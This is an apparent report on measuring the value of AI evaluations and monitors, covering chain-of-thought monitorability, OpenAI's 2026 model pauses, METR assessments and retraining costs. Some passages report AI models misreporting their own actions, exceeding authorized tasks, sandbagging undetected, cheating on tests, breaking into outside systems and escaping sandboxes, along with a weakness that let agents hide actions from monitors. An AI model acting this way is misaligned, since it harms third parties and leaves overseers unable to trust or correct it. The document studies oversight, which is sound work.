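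Experiments with looped models found a change in the opposite direction. These models pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors with only the final answer did much worse than monitors with the reasoning. In one small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, more loops also lowered the answer-only score more than the other monitors' scores on some tasks, so the reasoning became more valuable on those tasks. In several examples, the answer got shorter and left out the link to a cue in the question, although the reasoning still mentioned it. These hand-picked examples illustrate how less informative answers could explain the change, but they don't prove it.

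In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want developers to publish this gap, which they call uplift, for each type of threat. They note that the gap can shrink because the reasoning has become less useful or because monitoring from actions has improved. Reporting all three scores would help show which. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison with and without the reasoning, but they use different tasks, conditions and measures, so the figures don't show whose reasoning helps monitors most. Outsiders would need the raw reasoning to check the results, and developers have shared it with the evaluator METR in at least one assessment.

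### A case in which the answer was enough

A monitor that scores perfectly when it sees a model's reasoning can score just as well without it. Li, Ma and colleagues (November 2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, then repeated each question with a claim that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. With the claim present, the model chose that answer on 112 of 398 questions. It had answered 48 of those correctly without the claim, so the claim plausibly caused those switches.

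GPT-5.4 served as the monitor in a test of 22 cases, in half of which the expert's claim had changed the model's answer. It saw the question, the model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer, and it classified all 22 cases correctly. A simple rule based only on the final answer did too. The model had given the expert's wrong answer in every changed case and the correct answer in all the others, so seeing the reasoning could not improve accuracy.

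The reasoning may still help detect such influence, but these 22 cases were too easy to show it. A harder set would include questions on which the model would have chosen the expert's answer anyway. The simple rule would wrongly flag all of those, and a monitor that read the reasoning might flag fewer. Without the simple rule as a comparison, a reader could easily have credited the perfect score to the reasoning.

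Li and colleagues also found a monitor that did badly despite having plenty of information. DeepSeek-14B analysed 59 pieces of code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched them in 53%.

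One analysis claimed that a program would write past the end of its memory because some of its functions stopped counting at a certain character while others kept copying past it. All of the functions actually stop at that character. The jury accepted the claim, but two human reviewers rejected it. An independent expert given exactly the jury's information agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so a lack of evidence didn't cause the jury's errors. The experiment never withheld the reasoning, so it doesn't measure what the reasoning was worth to the jury. But it would be a mistake to blame the reasoning for the jury's errors and collect more of it.

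### What a source could add to decisions already made

Each of these comparisons needed new runs. It is also possible to estimate what a source could add from decisions that people have already made, provided there are records of the decision, the source and the correct answer. The method treats the decisions themselves as a data source. If $H$ stands for the human decisions and $S$ for the source, the potential gain is

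$$v(H,S) - v(H)$$

This is the marginal value of $S$ from earlier, with the human decisions in place of the other source.

In the release example at the 10% belief, equally accurate verdicts from past reviewers could replace one of the two tests. A log that was as accurate as the reviewers, with errors independent of theirs, could then add 1.115 per model, as the second test did. If the reviewers had copied their verdicts from the log, the log could not add anything. Both figures can be calculated without repeating any reviews.

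Like any value of information, this is an upper limit on what reviewers would gain from the source. The value can be positive even if reviewers had already seen the source, because they may have given it too little weight or a yes-or-no verdict may have left out some of what they knew. An organisation would need to find out which explanation applies before paying for more data, because supplying a log again won't help if reviewers ignore it.

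Researchers have applied this approach to chest X-ray diagnosis and to the detection of deepfakes, which are images or recordings faked with AI. They also used it to change the explanations that people see alongside an AI system's predictions. SHAP, a standard method, uses Shapley values to show how much each feature of a case contributed to the prediction. The new version highlights the information that adds to what people already use. In a study of people making decisions with AI, the error rate was compared with that of decisions made without AI. Predictions with the new explanations reduced errors by reliably more than predictions with standard SHAP. Part of a source's value therefore depends on directing people to what they don't already know.

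### Planted behaviours, detection scores and untrained readers

Researchers know the right answers in AuditBench because they trained the behaviours into the models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small part of the model in ways that tools can read, so a fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find. OpenAI's monitoring tests include tasks in which researchers instruct the model to misbehave, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Another difficulty is that better-behaved models give monitors fewer real violations to catch.

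The comparisons also measure detection rather than decisions. The AuditBench investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, so up to nine wrong guesses don't lower its score. Every target has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. A developer deciding whether to delay a release would need to know that rate and how many of the guesses are wrong.

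OpenAI's score penalises false alarms, but it can still rank sources in the wrong order for a particular decision. The release test in the earlier example would score 0.72 (80% × 90%), and the stricter test about 0.50 (50% × 99%). Yet for the developer with a starting belief of 0.5%, only the stricter test is worth anything.

The readers in these experiments were general-purpose models that worked from instructions, sometimes with a few examples, and had not been trained to use the particular source. This probably makes some tools in AuditBench look less valuable than they could be. It may also exaggerate what monitors lose without the reasoning, since a monitor trained on actions alone might learn to get more information from the actions. A similar problem arose when AIFS received unfamiliar analyses. It would be fairer to train one reader with the source and another without it, then test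 both on behaviours that neither had seen.

A source's measured value also depends on who reads it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a human could follow the reasoning, and treats the result as a lower bound on what monitors in general could detect. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors than the ones they tested. But agreement with expert labels no longer shows that a monitor is right once the monitor may be better than the experts. Researchers would then need another check, such as running the code to see whether a reported flaw is real.

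## Have evaluations and monitoring changed real decisions about AI models?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI shelved one model, limited what another could do and twice paused training. Each time, it cited a finding from its tests, its monitors or an outsider. Nobody repeated these decisions with the evidence withheld, so researchers have to use release plans, rules written beforehand and the order of events to infer what OpenAI would otherwise have done.

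| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Evidence it had |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | halted risky research runs, then paused some training for two weeks | its agents had broken into another company's systems |
| 7 August | restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra | early tests could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability |
| 3 September | released GPT-6 Astra with limited cyber functions | further tests had confirmed that level |
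| 20 September | stopped one training run, then paused work on its most capable models | an alert from its own monitoring |
| 28 September | shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | internal alignment tests |

### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but shelved the release over safety concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

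The October plan is the best available record of what OpenAI would have done without the tests. But developers usually plan release dates on the assumption that the tests will go well, so the plan shows that OpenAI acted on the results, not that it would have released an untested model. Staff might also have noticed the same behaviour while using the model themselves.

OpenAI's response fits the finding. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company will keep the underlying model and train it further instead of launching it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. If OpenAI had wanted to delay for purely legal or commercial reasons,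 it would not have needed to retrain the model on those faults.

Other pressures may still have mattered. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due the same week. Such pressures make a bad release more damaging to OpenAI, so a test result that the company might have tolerated in the spring could have been enough to stop a release in September.

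GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, did better in tests of the same kind, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI built these tests as traps, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the July break-in. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after the surrounding systems instead of its assigned task in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI thus released a model that stayed within its limits and held back the later one, which didn't, as we would expect if the tests affect its decisions. But two models are a very small sample, and these two also differed in other ways.

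OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite some adverse findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model, when told to evade monitoring in tests, could deliberately underperform without being detected. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Transformer, a publication about AI, highlighted how often the model was aware of being tested. This raises the concern that it behaved well in order to pass, which would make the reassuring results from the traps weaker evidence.

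OpenAI added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, although this takes significant computing power. The findings about evasion may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI justified the monitoring more generally, as a second layer of protection and a way to see how its models behave.

### Restrictions applied as a precaution

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety rules, ties safeguards to certain levels of capability. For example, a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

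On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra got a perfect score on one cyber benchmark, but some of the problems might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 newer vulnerabilities. It also had experts lead their own assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber functions.

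A rule written in advance is better evidence than timing alone that a result caused a decision, because the rule sets the response before anyone knows the result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates one new requirement to the determination of 7 August. Until then, OpenAI had required its new monitoring only for training and evaluations with tools. It then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

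The value of the tests after 7 August is harder to judge. The restrictions already applied while the answer was in doubt, so confirmation gave OpenAI a reason to keep them. OpenAI might have kept them even after a reassuring result. A model can fail a cyber test because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, so one failure leaves much doubt about what the model can do. The developer in the earlier example who started with a 20% belief in danger was in this position, and would have held the model back even after a reassuring result. OpenAI hasn't published a result that would have been enough to rule out the Critical level.

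The later tests may still have affected how tightly OpenAI limited the model and which safeguards it built. They could also have been valuable to others, such as people defending systems that Astra might attack.

Work resumed mostly because security improved. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until it had moved them to safer environments, and no test of the model's cyber skill could have shortened that wait. For its largest planned training run, OpenAI also asked for more evidence of alignment before going ahead, so a reassuring alignment test could have helped. It restarted that run on 28 August.

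OpenAI had taken a similar precaution in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model it treated as having High cyber capability, the level below Critical, and here too it had not established that the model met the threshold. Such precautions can be sensible when a mistake would do great harm. But they mean that most of the value of testing comes from the first worrying result, and later tests have to be conclusive to change anything.

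### An outside disclosure in July and an internal alert in September

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

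According to the timeline in programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure to ask about the attack. On 19 July, OpenAI linked an intrusion into its own systems to its cyber evaluations. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

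The outside disclosure came four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The credentials would probably have led OpenAI to Hugging Face anyway, in which case the disclosure saved a few days. It might have been worth more if it prompted OpenAI to start looking, but the dates alone don't show whether it did. The disclosure also made the breach public, and OpenAI might have responded differently if only the two companies had known about it.

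Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that signs of trouble had reached the company well before July's attack. These warnings did not prevent the attack, and OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run and evaluation that used tools.

OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Like a withholding test, this claim concerns a counterfactual, but OpenAI gives too little detail for outsiders to check how closely the testing matched the original events.

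Immediately after the incident, OpenAI halted research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. The August finding about Astra came later, so it cannot have been the reason. OpenAI attributed the wider slowdown, which included two weeks without reinforcement learning on models meant for release, to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. It did not say whether either alone would have been enough.

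Anthropic had somewhat similar evidence but chose differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta had also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. The companies may have differed in their safeguards or in how much a delay would hurt them, so a pause at one of them can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

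By August, OpenAI had a new monitoring system. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more capable investigators, and the most serious alerts go to staff. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

On 20 September a research model in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

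Stopping that run is the decision most clearly linked to a data source, because the alert concerned that specific run and staff stopped it the same day. Without the alert, the run would most likely have continued until someone noticed another way, which had taken days in July. The comparison with July isn't controlled, because OpenAI had also tightened its security and its staff were more watchful. The delay of two and a half hours also matters, because a quicker alert helps only if people act on it quickly. The delay was longer than the half hour in the August rule, though that rule covers only the most serious alerts.

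It is less clear whether evaluations and monitoring changed the decision on the wider pause, because July's incident had already made OpenAI cautious. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, tightened network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. The test results led to specific repairs, but there is no record of whether OpenAI would have resumed sooner without those results.

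The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives two further findings from October:

- After reviewing its models' past activity, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. It could hardly have done this without stored records, so here the logs had no obvious substitute.
- In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

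With a weakness like the second one, a monitor that raises no alerts is less reassuring than it looks.

### What METR could conclude about GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 drew on test scores, reasoning traces, and OpenAI's answers to questions about the model. The traces let METR look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. The answers covered matters an outsider can't test, such as training.

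For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, OpenAI again gave METR the raw chain of thought and updated questionnaire answers, along with information about internal incidents. In those incidents, the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch serious misalignment, since a company that notices these faults would probably also notice worse ones.

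METR says that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but it was also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Better behaviour, poorer detection or both could explain the lower number of flags. The traps described earlier help to separate these explanations, because they recorded what the model did.

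METR also tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted those attempts.

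| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the range that the tests can measure |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The interval in the middle row is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

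Each way of counting cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes overstates it, because finding a hidden answer is not the same as doing the work. If a developer held back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, it would release GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method and hold it back under either of the others. The decision would appear to rest on the evidence but would depend on which method the analyst chose.

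METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The time-horizon estimate, normally METR's central measurement, therefore probably had a leave-one-out value close to zero for that conclusion.

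OpenAI, the company under assessment, supplied the answers and incident reports and had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Findings every fortnight, three changes in five months

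Outsiders rarely see how a company's evaluations relate to its later actions. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, provides an unusually detailed record for Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. The firm held between 32,000 and 91,000 of these interviews a week. The case concerns product quality rather than catastrophic risk, but micro1, like an AI developer, has to decide whether a system already in use still works and whether to change it.

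From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, with about one batch a fortnight. They checked nine areas, such as delays, interruptions and whether sound matched picture, and flagged critical failures such as a dropped session. During the same period, micro1 changed the live agent's behaviour three times, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July.

Zhang and Esposito describe reliability with a simple equation:

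$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g(e_t) + \eta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the agent's reliability in week $t$, $g(e_t)$ is the improvement from that week's repair work, and $\eta_t$ is any unplanned change in reliability. Evaluation doesn't appear in the equation, so it can improve reliability only by changing the repairs. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, failures cost the same with or without evaluation. The paper's first proposition is that evaluation then has no value, and the firm loses what it spent on it. This applies the general rule about the value of information to a whole evaluation programme, so a firm can't sensibly set its evaluation budget without knowing its repair budget.

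More repair capacity doesn't always make findings more valuable. Zhang and Esposito give an example with two equally likely faults. Exactly one is real and causes a loss of 10, and repairing either costs 1.

| Repairs the firm can make | Expected net gain without a finding | Net gain with a finding | Value of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The finding keeps the firm from fixing the wrong thing if it can make only one repair. If it can make two, it could fix both things without the finding, which would then only help it avoid an unnecessary repair.

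micro1 received findings far more often than it changed its live agent. After the April change, critical failures rose for about six weeks before they fell, which could mean that a known problem had not yet been repaired. Zhang and Esposito think this pattern suggests that repairs were scarcer than information, but they add that bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. If repairs were the bottleneck, weekly evaluations would have added little.

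### When the reviewer changes

The scores were misleading until the researchers adjusted for who had given them. One reviewer scored every batch, and a second joined on 21 May. When both scored interviews from the same batch, the second reviewer's scores were lower by 0.79 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

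The new reviewer arrived just as the agent was improving, and the two effects cancelled out. The raw average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. Adjusted for differences between reviewers, it rose by 0.102 a month, and the scores from the reviewer who was there throughout rose by a similar 0.124. A manager who looked only at the raw average would have concluded that months of engineering had not improved the agent.

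A single correction for strictness wouldn't have solved this. The newcomer rated delays 1.4 standard deviations more harshly than the first reviewer, but the two almost agreed about the structure of the conversation, and the newcomer flagged fewer critical failures. They differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether an event had happened, such as the picture freezing. AI judges can differ in the same way, and Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each new version of a judge as a new reviewer.

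The adjustment has limits. The gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. If both had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve when it hadn't. The mix of people it interviewed also changed, with software roles rising from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

An evaluation describes the agent at one moment. Zhang and Esposito estimate how fast its reliability moved for reasons that the firm's log of changes doesn't explain, and use this to calculate how long a finding remains useful. If the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation is $P$ and unexplained movement adds $q$ each week, the uncertainty grows to a size $D$ after

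$$s = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

weeks. They set $D$ at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change in the scores around any of the three updates. Unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, so $q$ is about 0.0074, and their forecasts imply that $P$ is about 0.003. That gives (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks. After that long without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around its largest update, even if nobody had deployed anything.

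The five-week estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to measure the rate of drift precisely. The agent also changed in steps rather than steadily. One large step in late May did not match any entry in the log of live changes, and excluding it reduced the estimate of unexplained change to zero. The result is better evidence that a system can change without its owner's knowledge than that evaluations become outdated after a predictable time.

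Such a step could occur because someone changed a setting outside the code repository, because the supplier updated the underlying model without renaming it, or because a different mix of candidates applied. An AI developer that controls its own model can rule out a supplier's update, but its mix of users will still change.

The best interval between evaluations depends on costs as well as drift. When sampling error is small, Zhang and Esposito calculate it as $\sqrt{2c/(\kappa q)}$, where $c$ is the cost of a batch, $\kappa$ converts uncertainty into losses, and $q$ is the rate of drift. A system that drifts four times as fast therefore needs evaluation twice as often. They don't know $\kappa$ for micro1, so they can't say whether two weeks was the right interval.

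### Why a decision can follow a finding without resulting from it

By August the agent's adjusted score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The tickets came from candidates rather than reviewers, so they are some confirmation that the agent improved, but they don't show that the evaluations caused the improvement.

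To measure the programme's causal return, Zhang and Esposito would have needed to know how reliable the agent would have been without it. The firm evaluated the agent throughout and did not vary how intensively it did so. Leaving some groups of candidates out of the evaluation wouldn't have provided a comparison either, because all the candidates used the same agent and would have benefited from the same repairs.

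The order of events can't show whether findings led to changes. Zhang and Esposito checked whether code changes, including those not yet live, clustered around the dates on which reviewers signed off their scores. Of 27 groups of changes, 63% fell within seven days of a sign-off, compared with the 67% expected by chance. The chance figure is high because findings arrived so often that most changes would fall near one anyway. The lack of a cluster doesn't show that engineers ignored the findings, because the check could easily miss a real link. In a simulation where every change followed from a finding, with delays spread over three weeks, it detected the link only 37% of the time.

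Evaluation may have influenced one decision about a test version of the agent. Between May and early July, reviewers' average overall rating of that version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10. Engineers withdrew part of a recent repair, and the fault never reached real candidates. Nobody recorded whether the engineers had acted on the ratings or on their own testing. The cause of the decline is also unclear, because it had begun three weeks before the first of the changes that might have caused it, and ratings reached their lowest point the week after the withdrawal. In five months, no entry in the firm's log of changes cited an evaluation finding.

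OpenAI tests and monitors its models constantly, so almost any decision it makes will follow some finding. An event such as the Hugging Face breach can lead to both more testing and a pause, which makes the tests look like the cause of the pause. OpenAI also chooses which decisions to explain in public, and a developer may prefer to attribute a delay to its safety tests when a lawsuit or an unfinished product also contributed. Zhang and Esposito propose that firms record which finding motivated each change when they make it.

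They have no causal estimate, so they calculate how much of the reduction in interview tickets the programme must have caused to pay for itself. Reviewers cost micro1 $7,806 a month. In September the firm received 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have if interview tickets had kept pace with technical tickets since May. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme breaks even if it caused 18% of that reduction. At $25 a ticket, it must have caused 73%. These figures leave out the time engineers spent acting on the findings, and the average reduction from June to September was much smaller than September's.

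## What if the data also trains the model?

After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. The test results therefore affected the release decision and then, through the extra training, the model itself. OpenAI's reviewers could repeat the release decision using a file without those results, but that wouldn't show what model the company would have built without them.

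### Three uses of the same records

Suppose that a developer has a set of red-team transcripts, which are records of testers trying to make a model misbehave. It can use them in three ways, and each needs a different kind of denial run:

- Reviewers read the transcripts before deciding on a release. For the denial run, someone takes the transcripts out of the file. The model stays the same, and the main cost is the reviewers' time.
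- Engineers use the transcripts to adjust a filter or monitor, such as a program that flags suspicious conversations. For the denial run, they rebuild the program without the transcripts and run both versions on the same stored conversations.
- Engineers add the transcripts to the model's training data. An exact denial run now requires a second model, trained without them.

Rebuilding a filter usually takes little computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a small text classifier on about 198,000 documents. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train their language model. But replaying stored conversations through a filter misses some of a live filter's effects, because users may rephrase a blocked request or give up. And if engineers use a filter to choose training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, changing the filter changes the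 model, so an exact test again requires training a second model.

Even a second model may not be an exact comparison if the developer collects data in rounds. Flagged conversations come from a model in use, and the developer may train the next model on them. Without the red-team transcripts, the earlier model would have behaved differently, its users would have had different conversations, and the monitor would have flagged different ones. Deleting the transcripts from today's training data doesn't remove their effect on the later logs. Weather centres face a similar problem at the start of a denial run, but they can wait a few days for the effect of the withheld observations to fade. A developer would have to put the model trained without the transcripts into use and collect new logs.

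A data source can also shape a model without entering its training data, as when a bad test result leads the developer to retrain the model. If the developer still has the earlier version, comparing the two shows what the retraining changed. But without the bad result, engineers would probably have spent the time on other improvements, and nobody has built the model with those improvements.

### Training on a test can spoil it

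A test changes only what the developer knows about a model, whereas training changes how likely the model is to be dangerous. In the release example, the developer initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, and the test lowers the expected loss from 5 to 2.85. Suppose the developer can also train the model on the test cases, and this reduces that chance to 4%. That figure and the 40% in the last row are invented.

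| Use of the test cases | Chance of danger before the test | Dangerous models that the test catches | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | no test | 5 |
| Test only | 10% | 80% | 2.85 |
| Training only | 4% | no test | 4 |
| Both, and the test stays accurate | 4% | 80% | 1.44 |
| Both, and some dangerous models learn to pass | 4% | 40% | 2.96 |

If the test stays accurate, the two uses together save 3.56, more than the sum of what they save separately (2.15 and 1). But if training teaches some dangerous models to pass, the expected loss is 2.96, slightly worse than if the developer had never trained on the cases. The developer might not notice, because the test flags a similar share of models in both situations (12.8% in one and 11.2% in the other). New test cases that the developer kept out of training could reveal the difference.

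### Sixty-three training runs for twenty sources

Computing leave-one-out values for 20 sources used in training requires 21 training sets. Two runs on the same data can also produce different models if they use different random seeds, which determine choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer trains three models on each set, each with a different seed, the total is 21 × 3 = 63 training runs.

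Exact Shapley values need far more, so researchers often estimate them from a sample of the possible orders. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 64 random orders in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, a proposal for pricing training data.

| Values for 20 sources | Different training sets | Runs with three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 63 |
| Shapley, estimated from 64 random orders | up to 1,130 | up to 3,390 |
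| Shapley, exact | 1,048,576 | 3,145,728 |

Meta is one of the few developers that publish enough to estimate what these runs cost. It reported in 2024 that training its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and nearly 31 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, one run costs about $62 million and 63 runs cost $3.9 billion. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027, so 63 of them would cost more than $63 billion.

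OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually disclose how much computation or money went into their newest models. Outsiders therefore have to estimate both from guesses about hardware and training time. They can't easily count failed runs and smaller experiments, or tell how much of the total went into the later stages of training, where most safety data probably enters.

### Two models from the same data

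Repeated runs are necessary because a difference between two models may have nothing to do with the missing data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts. If $f$ is a measurement of the retrained model, such as its loss on a test question, and $\hat f$ is the prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

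where the averages are over random seeds. A better method can shrink the first term. The second is the variation between runs on identical data, and no method that looks only at the data can remove it.

Suppose a model's score on a safety test varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With three runs for each training set, chance alone typically makes two averages differ by about 0.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, the developer would need about 16 runs for each set. Testing 20 sources would then take 336 runs, covering the full training set and 20 sets that each leave out one source. At the usual 5% significance level, the developer should also expect one false alarm on average if none of the 20 sources has an effect.

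Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used many training runs to reduce this variation. They worked with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and 1,024 short training texts. They picked 50 texts at random, trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one of those 50, and repeated this with 50 seeds, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

Within each seed, all 51 models started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, in the same batches of eight. When the researchers removed a text, they left its batch with seven so that every other text stayed in place. As in the weather comparisons, this cancels the variation that the runs share. Li and colleagues still averaged each effect over 50 seeds. A source that makes up a twentieth of the data should have a larger effect than one text in 1,024, so measuring its effect would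 probably take fewer repeats.

Whether to average over seeds depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to keep buying a type of data for future models needs the average effect, but one investigating why a released model misbehaves needs to know how that particular model would have behaved without the data. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. They fix every random choice, which removes the second term in the equation, but the answer may then hold only for that seed.

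### What takes the place of the missing data

Removing data also leaves a gap in the training run, and researchers have to decide how to fill it.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues removed up to a quarter of a larger set of texts without replacing it, so the models trained for fewer steps. They point out that the comparison with the full model therefore includes the effect of less training. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a small part of the remaining data so that all their models trained on the same amount of text. In the last stage of training, they also replaced some of the removed documents with other scientific ones to keep the share of science similar.

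A source's measured value depends on whether other data replaces it in training. Removing the source without a replacement measures its value compared with nothing, while replacing it measures its value compared with more of something else. The second comparison is closer to the choice that a developer with a fixed training budget faces, because a developer that stopped using red-team transcripts would probably use other conversations instead.

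### Small models as stand-ins

The most common way to save money is to train small models with and without the data and assume that a large model would respond the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) checked this assumption by training models of several sizes on the same ten training sets. Six each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four.

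Their large model had 760 million parameters, and a proxy model with 57 million took 1/175 as much computation to train. For each of six collections of test text, the researchers compared the two models' losses across the ten training sets. The losses were generally highly correlated, so a training set that gave the small model a relatively low loss usually did the same for the large one.

This held on some tests even when the small model's answers were no better than guesses. Its loss, which measures how much probability it gives to the correct text, can improve before its answers do. A small model might therefore show some effect of safety data on a skill it doesn't yet have.

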